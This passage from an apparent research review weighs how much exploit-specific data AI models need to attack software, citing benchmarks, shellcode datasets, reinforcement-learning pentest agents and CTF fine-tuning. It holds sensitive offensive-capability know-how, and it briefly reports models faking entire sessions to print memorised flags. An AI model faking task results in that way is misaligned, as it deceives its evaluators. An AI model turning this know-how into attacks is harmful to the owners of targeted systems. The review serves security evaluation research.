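Later work from the same group at the University of Illinois answers some of this. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, used 14 web flaws, all disclosed after the training data of their GPT-4 version ended. They made sure that the agents did not search for the flaws online, and they withheld the descriptions. (The flaws were public by then, so "zero-day" here means only that nobody had told the agents about them.)

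A planning agent sent specialised agents to try different types of attack. This team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries, about twice as many as a single agent that wasn't given descriptions of the flaws. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none.

That is decent evidence that GPT-4 could exploit some simple web flaws without copying the exploit. But it doesn't test pretraining alone, because the researchers had collected five or six web documents for each specialised agent, and the success rate per try fell by about half without them. They describe the documents as relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", so it is unclear whether the documents covered a general type of attack or something closer to the answer.

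The experiment also tested the older single agent with descriptions of the flaws, and it exploited roughly three-quarters of them. This comes close to the test Rohlf wanted. But the paper mentions the ban on searching only in its account of the new agents, so the older agent may have been allowed to search.

CVE-Bench addressed the sampling problem by taking all 40 of its flaws from a window of about six weeks in 2024. The researchers included critical flaws in free, open-source web applications if they could reproduce them. The agents used the newer GPT-4o. Given the description and five tries, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws according to the paper's abstract and introduction, but 25% according to its conclusion. Daniel Kang (2025), in a talk on *CVE-Bench*, gave about 15% with the description and 10% without. Kang, a co-author of both papers, said the group built the test partly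 to find out whether its earlier sets of flaws were representative.

On any of these figures, the 87% success rate was a poor guide to how agents would do on critical web flaws in general. The effect of the description also shrank, from 80 percentage points to about five on Kang's figures. This would fit if the description had mainly led the first agent to easy public exploits, but there are other possible explanations. Many of the CVE-Bench flaws may have been too hard for GPT-4o even with a description. Agents without a description also sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application, which counted as a success.

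### Testing for memorised exploits

The training data for a model trained in 2026 may well include exploits for all 15 of the flaws that were new in 2024. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that publicly reproduced CVE examples are likely to be in the training data of modern code models. So "general" pretraining text contains some exploit-specific data, and a model that appears to need no examples of exploits may have been trained on thousands of them.

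Researchers can look for memorisation by comparing how a model performs on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. Wang and colleagues did this for four models in CyberGym.

| Model | Flaws disclosed before the cutoff | Flaws disclosed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
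| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the models did about equally well on both groups, but GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the newer flaws. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few successes, but the data can't rule out that memory helped GPT-4.1 on the older flaws. Without a description, GPT-4.1 triggered five of the 142 newer flaws (3.5%), the same rate as for the whole set. *PentestEval* (2025) made a similar comparison on the tasks that make up a simulated intrusion and found no consistent advantage for older flaws. Its newer group also includes flaws that never had a CVE entry, so the two groups may differ in more than age.

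Another precaution is to make memorised answers useless. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that made up an entire session in one response, including the computer's replies, and then printed a flag (the hidden string that proves success) from their training data. ExploitGym generates a new flag for each target, so an agent has to break in to read it.

An agent could still break in with a remembered exploit, so ExploitGym has a second AI agent read the record of each successful attempt and reject any that reproduced a known public exploit or used a different flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them didn't count because it had used a different flaw. To check the judges, people labelled 58 attempts by whether the exploit used the intended flaw. One judging model agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. These labels don't show how well a judge can recognise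 an exploit that the agent remembered.

Most of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have no complete public solution, so copying is less of a concern. The exception is a group of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, taken from a contest with published exploits and detailed write-ups.

GPT-5.4 wrote a working exploit for a flaw in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because a fuzzer reported the flaw only after the model's training data ended. The model started from a brief description and a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of the engine. The researchers had switched off several of the browser's usual protections, and the exploit failed when they were on.

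None of these controls removes exploits for similar flaws from the training data. A model that exploits a database flaw from last week may have trained on hundreds of older database exploits, which a cutoff date doesn't exclude. Measuring how much those exploits contribute would require pretraining a model on text without any exploit material and comparing it with an ordinary one.

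## Small models trained on exploits or by trial and error

Before large language models, a model built to help with exploits had to learn nearly everything from data its makers supplied. Some researchers trained models to translate English descriptions into exploit code, and others let a program practise on simulated networks until it learned which attacks worked. The data requirement is easier to see in these projects than in GPT-4, because their makers could count the data they used.

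### Translating English into shellcode

*Shellcode_IA32* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for the first approach. Shellcode is the payload of an exploit, named for its usual job of opening a command shell for the attacker. Programmers typically write it in assembly language, which gives them direct control over the processor and memory but is slow and difficult to write.

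The researchers collected shellcode for Linux on 32-bit Intel processors published between 2000 and 2020, mostly on Exploit-DB and a similar archive. They paired each instruction with an English description of what it does, using the original programmer's comment if there was one and otherwise writing their own. About a tenth of the material came from textbooks and tutorials. This produced 3,200 pairs, of which 510 match one description to several lines of code, because some steps make no sense when split up.

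That dataset is very small. It has roughly 44,000 words and symbols, an average of about 14 per pair, which is about a thousandth of what Chen and colleagues used for fine-tuning in 2026. Collecting more examples automatically would have been difficult because most assembly code on the web isn't shellcode. Researchers working on ordinary Python had been able to take almost 600,000 rough examples from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

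The first model learned from 2,560 of the pairs with no pretraining. Training took 28 minutes on average, without a graphics card. The best version reproduced 51% of the 320 test snippets exactly. A version with four layers instead of one got only 19% right, probably because the larger network had too many adjustable numbers to set from so few examples.

In a follow-up, *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2022), the same group replaced names and numbers with placeholders before training and put them back afterwards, so the model no longer had to learn every possible value. Together with some simpler cleaning, this raised exact matches for the model without pretraining from 39% to 83% on the same 3,200 pairs. CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that had already trained on code in six programming languages, reached 90%.

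When the researchers checked CodeBERT's snippets by hand, 93% did what the description asked. They also tested it on 30 complete shellcodes, averaging 27 lines. Of these, 21 compiled and ran, and 16 contained no errors. On average, 96% of the lines in a program were right, but one wrong line is enough to ruin a shellcode. If the errors had been spread at random, only about a third of 27-line programs would have been flawless, rather than just over half, so the mistakes must have clustered in some programs.

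The model produced 16 working shellcodes out of 30, but a person had to describe each program step by step, in the right order, and often name the exact part of the processor to use. The model never saw a target or a vulnerability, so the result doesn't show that it can attack computers. The training data only has to be prepared once, but each new shellcode still takes the time of someone who already knows how it works and can dictate it. A script kiddie can't do that, but can pick one of Metasploit's 1,706 payloads instead.

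### A larger dataset with few exploits in it

*EVIL* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) extended the task to code that disguises a payload. Antivirus software may recognise plain shellcode, so attackers often encode it with a Python program and add a short assembly routine that decodes it on the target.

The Python dataset has 15,540 pairs, nearly five times as many as Shellcode_IA32, but only 1,114 of them (7%) come from exploits. The other 14,426 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the researchers included them to teach the model general Python. The assembly dataset grew modestly, to 3,715 pairs. For each language, the researchers tested the models on 20 complete programs kept out of the training data.

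| Result, judged by people | Python encoders | Assembly decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct snippets, model without pretraining | 50% | 56% |
| Correct snippets, CodeBERT | 68% | 62% |
| Programs with every snippet correct, CodeBERT | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

CodeBERT leads the other model by about 18 percentage points in Python, which was part of its pretraining, and by about 6 in assembly, which wasn't. Liguori and colleagues attribute this difference to the pretraining. CodeBERT is also larger and has a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that pretraining on general code can partly make up for a shortage of exploit examples.

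The assembly result is harder to explain by the number of examples. CodeBERT got 93% of snippets right in the shellcode study and only 62% in this one, although this training set was slightly larger. Accuracy probably fell because the test programs were decoders, while most of the training examples came from ordinary shellcode. If so, even a fairly small change in the type of code made most of the old examples less useful.

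### Why similarity scores mislead

Checking code by hand is slow, so researchers often score how similar a model's output is to a reference answer. A common score, BLEU-4, comes from machine translation and counts the sequences of up to four words or symbols that the two texts share. In the EVIL experiments, CodeBERT scored about 83% on BLEU-4 in both languages, but people judged only 68% and 62% of its snippets correct.

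*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 such measures with human judgement. In one example, a line of Python should check whether a number is odd. If the model writes "equal" instead of "not equal", the line checks for even numbers, but because only one character has changed, it still scores 0.94 out of 1 on a measure based on the number of edits. Correct answers can also score low. There are several ways to copy a value from one part of the processor to another, and a correct answer that used a different method from the reference scored only 0.31.

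People judged 53% of the assembly snippets correct, while the measures' average scores for the same snippets ranged from 17% to 87%. BLEU-4's average of 57% was close mostly because its errors roughly cancelled out. It scored correct snippets too low, at 81% on average, and wrong ones too high, at 39%. For individual snippets, its correlation with human judgement was only about 0.2 in assembly and 0.1 in Python (1 would be perfect agreement).

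Stricter tests also misjudge code. Compiling the code catches broken syntax, but 72% of the wrong assembly snippets and 79% of the wrong Python snippets compiled. Requiring an exact match never accepts wrong code, but it rejected 21% of the correct assembly snippets and 57% of the correct Python snippets.

Even the human reviewers only judged whether each snippet matched its description. They did not run the code against a vulnerable program, which CVE-Bench and ExploitGym do, so a figure such as "93% correct" from this research can't be compared with their success rates.

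### The same approach in 2026

*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic by using vaguer descriptions. A programmer might write "negate the result" without saying where the result is, so the model has to infer the location from the previous steps. The new dataset has 2,167 pairs, which three annotators with experience in assembly and offensive security described and checked.

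The researchers also replaced human reviewers with a program that accepts the model's code if symbolic execution shows that it leaves the processor and memory in the same state as the reference code. The program's results correlate well with human judgments, at about 0.84.

The best of nine models was CodeT5+, which has 220 million parameters and had already been trained on general code. After fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand pairs, it got 63% of the snippets right when it was also given the two previous descriptions. DeepSeek-Coder, which has 6.7 billion parameters but was not fine-tuned on shellcode, got 40% to 42%. So a small amount of specialised data let a model beat one 30 times its size.

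The study doesn't show that AI in general still needs such data to write shellcode, and the strongest models of 2026 might do much better without fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial systems such as ChatGPT because of their restrictions on offensive code. They also ran the models they prompted in a compressed form to save memory.

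DeepSeek-Coder did worst when the previous descriptions were irrelevant to the current one, with its accuracy falling to about 8%. Its scores on measures that give credit for including the right words fell much less than its rate of exact matches, so it may often have written the requested code along with code for the earlier descriptions. That would be a failure to follow the format, and would be weak evidence about its knowledge of assembly.

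### Learning which exploit to run

The second approach is reinforcement learning. For the thesis *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2018) built a simulator in which agents could practise. The thesis treats an attack on a network as a game. Each turn, the agent picks a machine and either scans it for a particular service or launches an exploit against that service. Each exploit has a preset probability of working. The agent earns 10 points for taking over a machine with sensitive data and loses 1 point for every action.

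The agents learned by a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, which Schwartz set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The number α sets the size of the correction, and was 0.1 for the agents that kept their estimates in a table.

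Suppose such an agent starts with all its estimates at zero and then takes over a sensitive machine. The reward is 10 − 1 = 9, so the estimate for that exploit rises from 0 to 0.9. The next time the agent takes the step that leads to this situation, the 0.9 raises the estimate for that step. After many rounds of practice, the agent can follow the highest estimates from the edge of the network to the sensitive machines.

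Schwartz tested this on three simulated networks, each with 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines. The agents knew the layout but not which exploits would work. Each trained for two minutes on a laptop and then made 30 test runs of up to 500 actions. The table compares choosing actions at random with two of the agents, one that stored its estimates in a lookup table and one that calculated them with a small neural network.

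| | Random choice | Table of estimates | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, runs solved | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-site network, runs solved | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Multi-site network, runs solved | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Practice rounds in two minutes | none | 234,000 to 266,000 | 4,000 to 4,600 |

The agents needed only a small part of this practice. They came close to the best possible score after about 150 rounds on the standard network and about 1,000 on the single-site network.

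On the single-site network, an untrained agent that chose actions at random (the random-choice column) reached both sensitive machines in 97% of its runs, since it could keep trying exploits until some worked. Its fastest run took 69 actions, while the trained agents' fastest runs took three or four because they had learned to take a short route and avoid useless exploits. The exploits were entries in the simulator, each with a chance of success, and no agent wrote any code.

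DeepExploit, a tool from 2018, applied the same idea to real software by using reinforcement learning to choose among Metasploit's exploits. Here too, the training data was for learning which exploit to pick, because people had already written the exploits.

### Why practice gets expensive

Each additional machine or exploit gives the agent more choices, and many more situations to learn about. In Schwartz's simulator, the number of possible actions is

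2 × M × E

for M machines and E exploitable services, since the agent can scan or exploit each service on each machine. With 16 machines and five services, that makes 160 actions, which is easily manageable.

The number of possible states grows far faster than the number of actions. The agent may or may not have taken over a machine, and may or may not be able to reach it. Each service on the machine can be present, absent or unknown. One machine with five services has 2 × 2 × 3⁵ = 972 possible states. Two machines have 972², or about 945,000, and 16 machines have 972¹⁶, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷. With 16 machines, adding a sixth service raises the number of actions only from 160 to 192, but it multiplies the number of states by 3¹⁶, about 43 million.

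These are upper limits, and an agent never meets most of the combinations. The services on a given machine don't change during practice, and a good route passes through only a few machines, so a few hundred rounds could be enough. But the problem appeared when Schwartz added machines to the networks and kept the training time at two minutes. The neural-network agent's results fell rapidly beyond 18 machines. The best table-based agent maintained its results up to 33 machines but did worse than random choice at 43. Longer training would probably have helped, at least up to a point.

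Adding exploits had a less predictable effect. On a network of 18 machines, the best agent with a table stayed close to the optimum even with 51 exploitable services, while the neural-network agent did little better than random choice. Schwartz thinks this was partly because a larger neural network runs more slowly, so the agent got less practice in its two minutes of training.

Real collections are also much larger than 51. Metasploit has 2,629 exploits, and if each counted as a separate service in this scheme, an agent facing 16 machines would have more than 84,000 actions to choose from. Most would be pointless, such as running a Windows exploit against a Linux server. A person can rule these out with a simple table of which exploit fits which product, but an agent that starts from nothing has to learn which ones fail by trying them.

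Failed attempts take almost no time in a simulator that runs about 2,000 rounds a second, but practice on real machines is slow. If each attempt took five seconds and a round averaged 100 attempts, the 1,000 rounds that the agents needed on the single-site network would take nearly six days, plus the time to restore the machines after each round. An attacker can't practise like this on a victim's network without a high risk of being noticed.

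### From the practice machine to a new one

Training in a simulator before attacking a real machine could avoid the delay, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that what an agent has learned often no longer applies. They trained an existing agent on a virtual machine with one known flaw, CVE-2018-7600. The agent did much worse on a differently configured machine with the same flaw, even though it needed the same exploit.

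They modelled the second machine on real computers they had found through Shodan. The vulnerable program might use a different port, or the machine might run another operating system or have several unrelated services open. An agent trained on only one machine can't learn which of that machine's features matter. It may learn to launch the exploit whenever a certain combination of ports is open, and then fail when one of them is closed.

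This is an example of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. *Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019) compares an overfitted network to a look-up table. For an agent that selects exploits, the comparison is awkward because a hand-written table matching product versions to exploits would not have been affected by the ports.

Zhou and colleagues propose domain randomisation as a remedy, which researchers first used widely in robotics. A robot that has practised under many kinds of simulated lighting is less likely to fail under the light in a real room. Their system similarly creates many simulated versions of a vulnerable machine, varying the details that shouldn't matter, and trains the agent across them so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In their experiments on vulnerable virtual machines, agents could attack similar machines without retraining and learned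 to attack machines with other flaws more quickly.

A large language model generates the variations because they have to be plausible as well as different, and a random mix of operating systems and services could describe a machine that can't exist. So by 2024, this line of research was already using a pretrained model to supply practice data for agents that lacked its knowledge.

### How far data was the obstacle

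Training data for the translation models was scarce. Twenty years of public shellcode gave only 3,200 pairs, and someone who could read assembly had to describe each new one. But the largest improvement on those pairs came mainly from replacing names and numbers with placeholders. The studies also didn't compare the same model trained on different amounts of exploit data, so they don't show how much ten times as many pairs would have raised accuracy.

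The reinforcement-learning agents had plenty of practice data, since a laptop could generate a quarter of a million rounds in two minutes. But they lacked practice on machines realistic and varied enough for what they learned to carry over. This is closer to the problem Buchanan and colleagues raised about access to a victim's network.

These models were also limited by the tasks they learned, which more data would not have changed. Even a perfect translator would need a user who could dictate the shellcode. A selector, however accurate, could only choose among exploits that people had written, and Metasploit's automatic mode and AutoSploit could already run those without any training. Together with the lack of data, this gave attackers in 2020 good reason to ignore both kinds of model.

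## How little exploit data a pretrained language model needs

A large language model starts with much relevant knowledge from pretraining, unlike the shellcode translators and the agents trained in simulators. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 486 recorded successful attempts at CTF challenges. The share of new challenges it solved rose from 22.0% to 31.9%.

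### 486 successful attempts

CTF-Dojo is a set of 658 practice challenges for agents, drawn from 50 contests between 2011 and 2025. An expert can take up to an hour to set one up by hand. A language model did this in about half a second per challenge, and 650 of the 658 then ran reliably. This cut E, the time people spend building practice environments, from as much as 658 hours to very little.

Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges and captured the flag 1,006 times. If they made 12 attempts at every challenge, about one in eight succeeded. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two successes per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate. This left 486 trajectories from 274 challenges.

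They used these to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested the fine-tuned models on 323 other challenges. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving about 71 of them to about 103. Of the 32 extra solutions, 16 were in a high-school contest, 11 were among the 192 challenges from a university contest, and five were among the 40 from professional contests.

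Most of this training data has little to do with exploiting software. Of the 274 challenges that the larger models solved, 141 were cryptography puzzles, which require breaking a weak encryption scheme. Only 20 targeted a compiled program, and eight targeted a website. The model clearly improved at CTFs, but the overall score doesn't show how much it improved at writing exploits.

### Twenty times the data

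The same group's *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated trajectories without practice environments. One language model played the contestant and another played the computer, inventing the output of each command. The group started from 6,188 write-ups, which are contestants' published accounts of how they solved a challenge. The model playing the computer had the write-up and the flag, and could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. This produced 9,464 usable trajectories.

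The table shows the share of the 323 test challenges that each model solved, with the gain per hundred trajectories in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 486 trajectories (CTF-Dojo) | After 9,464 synthetic trajectories (Cyber-Zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% (1.2 points) | 23.2% (0.10 points) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% (1.2 points) | 29.1% (0.10 points) |
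| Qwen3, 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% (2.0 points) | 33.4% (0.12 points) |

For the largest model, the two datasets gave almost the same result. The 1.5-point difference is about five challenges, which could easily be chance. The smaller models gained three or four points from the larger dataset.

Zhuo and colleagues also trained the models on parts of the CTF-Dojo data and describe the improvement as nearly linear. The one exception they mention is the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 19.8% after 100 trajectories and 20.1% without any. The difference is one challenge, which shows how noisy the curve is but doesn't show that the training did harm.

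Extending the line would be a mistake because, at 2.0 points per hundred trajectories, the largest model would solve every challenge after about 3,800 trajectories and an impossible 215% of them after 9,464. The easiest gains are also mostly gone. After training on CTF-Dojo, the model solved 76 of the 91 high-school challenges, so a perfect score there would add less than five points to the total. Any further improvement would have to come mainly from the university contest, where it still failed nearly nine times in ten.

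The gain per hundred trajectories also depends on the model. Training on the same 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories raised the scores of eight models by 4.6 to 16.7 points, so the figure of two points per hundred applies only to one model and one dataset.

The quality of the trajectories also seems to matter a lot. When Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on trajectories from only a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it solved 58.2% of the high-school contest, compared with 60.4% before fine-tuning. That is roughly 950 trajectories, if they were spread evenly across the challenges. With about half as many trajectories from CTF-Dojo, the same model reached 71.4%. One likely reason is that a real computer produced the output in the CTF-Dojo trajectories, while a language model guessed it in the Cyber-Zero ones.

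Training on several solutions to the same challenge also helped. The 14-billion-parameter model solved about 11 of the 192 university challenges when trained on one synthetic trajectory per write-up, and 19 when trained on three. A model may learn more about recovering from mistakes by seeing several routes to the same answer than from seeing one.

### Write-ups and teachers

The figure of 486 leaves out a lot of help from people and from larger models.

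Even in CTF-Dojo, human write-ups helped produce the trajectories. The researchers collected 8,361 write-ups and found matches for 150 of the 658 challenges. Providing the matching write-ups as hints raised the share of challenges solved from 23.9% to 32.5% for Qwen3-Coder and from 30.4% to 33.9% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then deleted the write-ups from the trajectories, so the smaller models trained on solutions that looked unaided.

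Cyber-Zero depends entirely on write-ups. If each took an hour to write, which is only a guess, the 6,188 write-ups represent more than three years of full-time work. Contestants had already done and published that work, so for an attacker who copies the method, it adds almost nothing to P, the time spent producing exploit-specific data.

The larger models acted as teachers, and the choice of teacher made some difference. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after training on Qwen3-Coder's successes alone, 31.3% on DeepSeek-V3's alone, and 31.9% on both. On the same test, Qwen3-Coder scored 24.5% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 30.3%. The student could do better than Qwen3-Coder partly because it trained only on successful attempts, some of which Qwen3-Coder had completed with a hint.

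So fine-tuning seems mostly to have given a smaller model an ability that larger ones already had. The 486 trajectories are a measure of how many examples it takes to pass on part of a skill from a capable teacher, and creating the skill in the first place may take far more.

Varying the challenges also produced more successes. The researchers changed details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their simulated machines. Over four attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 without them. A simple explanation, which the researchers mention, is that a new configuration sometimes repaired a challenge that the automatic set-up had got wrong. They also suggest that variety prevents overfitting, but the teachers weren't learning between attempts.

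### Thousands of exploits, but nobody ran the results

Chen and colleagues at Cisco fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on finished exploits instead of trajectories. They tested it on 68 flaws that were not among its more than 4,500 training examples. The scores are out of 26.

| Type of flaw | Flaws tested | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (running commands on the target) | 46 | 6.58 | 9.38 |
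| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 22 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

These scores come from another language model, GPT-5.2, which compared each exploit with a reference version from Exploit-DB. The researchers did not run the exploits and leave that to future work, so the results don't show how many would have succeeded before or after the training.

The scoring scheme also measures more than success: only five of the 26 points are for targeting the flaw accurately, and others are for things such as documentation and avoiding damage. On remote code execution, avoiding damage accounted for 0.87 of the 2.80-point gain, documentation for 0.28, and targeting accuracy for 0.26, rising from 0.77 to 1.03 out of five. Much of the improvement may have come from the model learning to write tidier, safer-looking code, which would score better even if the exploit failed.

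The researchers suggest that results on path traversal got worse because it relies on simple patterns that a model can memorise, whereas remote code execution takes longer reasoning. The drop could also come from an imbalance in the training data, since only 234 examples (about 5%) were path traversal flaws, compared with 821 for SQL injection, an attack on a site's database. It is hard to tell why results fell, because the test covered 22 flaws and the researchers did not experiment with different amounts of data.

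Larger models did better on remote code execution without this training. Qwen3 scored 10.44 with 30 billion parameters and 12.21 with 235 billion, and OpenAI's o3 scored 16.96. On this measure, choosing a larger model improved the score more than training on 4,500 examples did. But the scores don't measure skill alone. GPT-5 scored only 4.10, and it had refused more than 82% of requests for exploits in the researchers' early tests.

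### When most attempts fail

Reinforcement learning could avoid the need for a teacher, but only if the model succeeds often enough to learn from its practice.

A common method has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt fails and the only reward is for success, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and the model makes k attempts. The chance of getting both a success and a failure to compare is

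1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ

If a model succeeds 3% of the time, a group of four attempts has about an 11% chance of including both a success and a failure, so almost nine in ten groups are wasted. At a 30% success rate, the chance is about 75%. A model that is already fairly good can therefore improve through practice much more efficiently than a weak one.

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, dealt with this in two ways. Before letting an 8-billion-parameter model practise, they trained it on more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines, which they split into about 14,000 steps. During practice, they also gave small rewards for commands that ran properly and small penalties for those that failed, so even unsuccessful attempts could differ in value. (This has a drawback, since a command can run perfectly well and still achieve nothing.)

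The researchers tested each part of the training separately on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 simulated intrusion tasks, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional CTF challenges. The model had three tries at each task.

| Training | AutoPenBench, solved of 33 | Cybench, solved of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1 | 3 |
| Imitating the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Rewards for matching the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
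| Practice only | 3 | 4 |
| Rewards for matching the walkthroughs, then practice | 8 | 6 |

The full training raised success from 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench and from 7.5% to 15.0% on Cybench. These relative gains are large, but they amount to only seven more tasks on AutoPenBench and three on Cybench, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The pattern still fits the arithmetic above, because practice added more once the model had some skill to build on.

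Plain imitation of 500 walkthroughs surprisingly achieved nothing, although imitation of 486 trajectories worked well in CTF-Dojo. The walkthroughs recorded commands and results but not the experts' reasoning, which Kong and colleagues had another language model reconstruct. This may have made them less useful to imitate. The two projects also started from different models and used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

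He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, reviewed 81 papers and found a shift from copying experts towards learning from rewards. Pen-Strategist, a 2026 system, used reward-based training to improve its choice of strategy and completed 47.5% more tasks on average. The survey identifies the number of attempts needed as the main bottleneck for such systems, and still lists the scarcity of good training data as an open problem.

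All these CTF scores may partly reflect memorisation. Their survey describes a 2026 test called CTFusion that detected 71 cases of agents using memorised material, and success fell by 29% once these were removed. Zhuo and colleagues kept the test challenges out of their fine-tuning data, but Qwen3's pretraining data could have included public write-ups of them. If so, some of the gain would come from the model getting better at using answers it had already seen.

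### Skill that nobody aimed for

All of these studies deliberately added exploit-specific data, but Anthropic reports a large improvement without doing so. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made it better at patching flaws.

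The improvement was sudden. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

Some evidence from smaller models suggests that skill at software engineering does not carry over to security. Zhuo and colleagues draw this conclusion in Cyber-Zero, where they tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair software. The larger one solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, while a similar model without that training solved 23.2%. The smaller one solved none, but they also found that it often failed to follow basic instructions. Very narrow training seems to have damaged the models, so the results are probably not a fair test of whether broad coding ability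 helps.

It is also unclear what "explicitly" covers in Anthropic's statement. The statement would be true of a model whose pretraining text contained many exploits, as long as nobody had included them to teach hacking. It might also be true if the model had practised fixing bugs that happened to be vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, comes closer to testing how little exploit data a model needs. Anthropic describes the model, released in July 2026, as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". According to Quartz (2026), the company had made the same choice for Opus 4.8, but Opus 5 was better at security work. On a test using open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5. It produced working exploits for only four of the challenges,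 while Mythos 5 produced them for 13.

The ability to find flaws may come with general skill, while writing exploits may need its own training. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to its deliberate choice to avoid training on offensive tasks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the company's account of Mythos Preview, which was strong at writing exploits, supposedly without such training. Anthropic also places Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills like exploit development. If both accounts are right, the lack of special training can't be the only reason Opus 5 is behind. The Mythos models may be more capable in general.

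Anthropic also tried to hold the skill back. ITPro quotes the company as saying that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", without explaining how. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's results as showing security skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the model had improved overall. The effort may have worked, but nobody outside the company knows what Opus 4.7 would have scored without it.

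### Taking the knowledge out of pretraining

Comparing models trained with and without security text would give clearer evidence, and researchers have run that kind of experiment in other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text from which they had filtered medical content, down to individual words. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest learned about medicine so slowly that it would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model. Other abilities suffered much less.

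*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of training data. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. The researchers say that filtering out toxic language does not protect a model nearly as well. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents.

There seems to be no published test that does the same for security text, and the result of one would be hard to predict. The details of a specific flaw in a product are precise and appear in few places, so a filter could probably remove them. But writing an exploit also requires understanding how programs store data, handle input and fail. Ordinary programming manuals and bug reports are full of this information, and removing them would make the model much worse at coding.

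A model trained on data with exploits filtered out might therefore still be able to work out some of them. Counting the exploits it could write would show how much of current models' skill comes from general ability. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that exploit skill emerges from coding and reasoning remains plausible but largely untested.

### A need that others had already met

The strongest objection to calling the data requirement small is that a few hundred trajectories are enough only because the model was already pretrained on a huge number of relevant documents. People have published exploits, advisories and write-ups for decades, and model developers collected much of this along with the rest of the web.

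The web contains a lot of such text. For *RedSage* (2026), a project to build a security-focused language model, researchers ran a classifier over a large web collection and found about 125 million documents possibly related to security, totaling 89.8 billion tokens. After removing duplicates and selecting further, they kept about 13 million documents, totaling 11.7 billion tokens. Even this smaller collection is more than 700 times as large as the CTF-Dojo trajectories, which total at most 16 million tokens.

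Most of those documents are probably not exploits, since security text also includes news, product pages and advice about passwords. The figures show that the web contains plenty of material on the subject, but they don't measure how much of it teaches a model to attack anything. The scores before fine-tuning are more direct evidence that the model had already learned a good deal. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version solved 65.9% of the high-school challenges before Zhuo and colleagues trained it on any trajectories.

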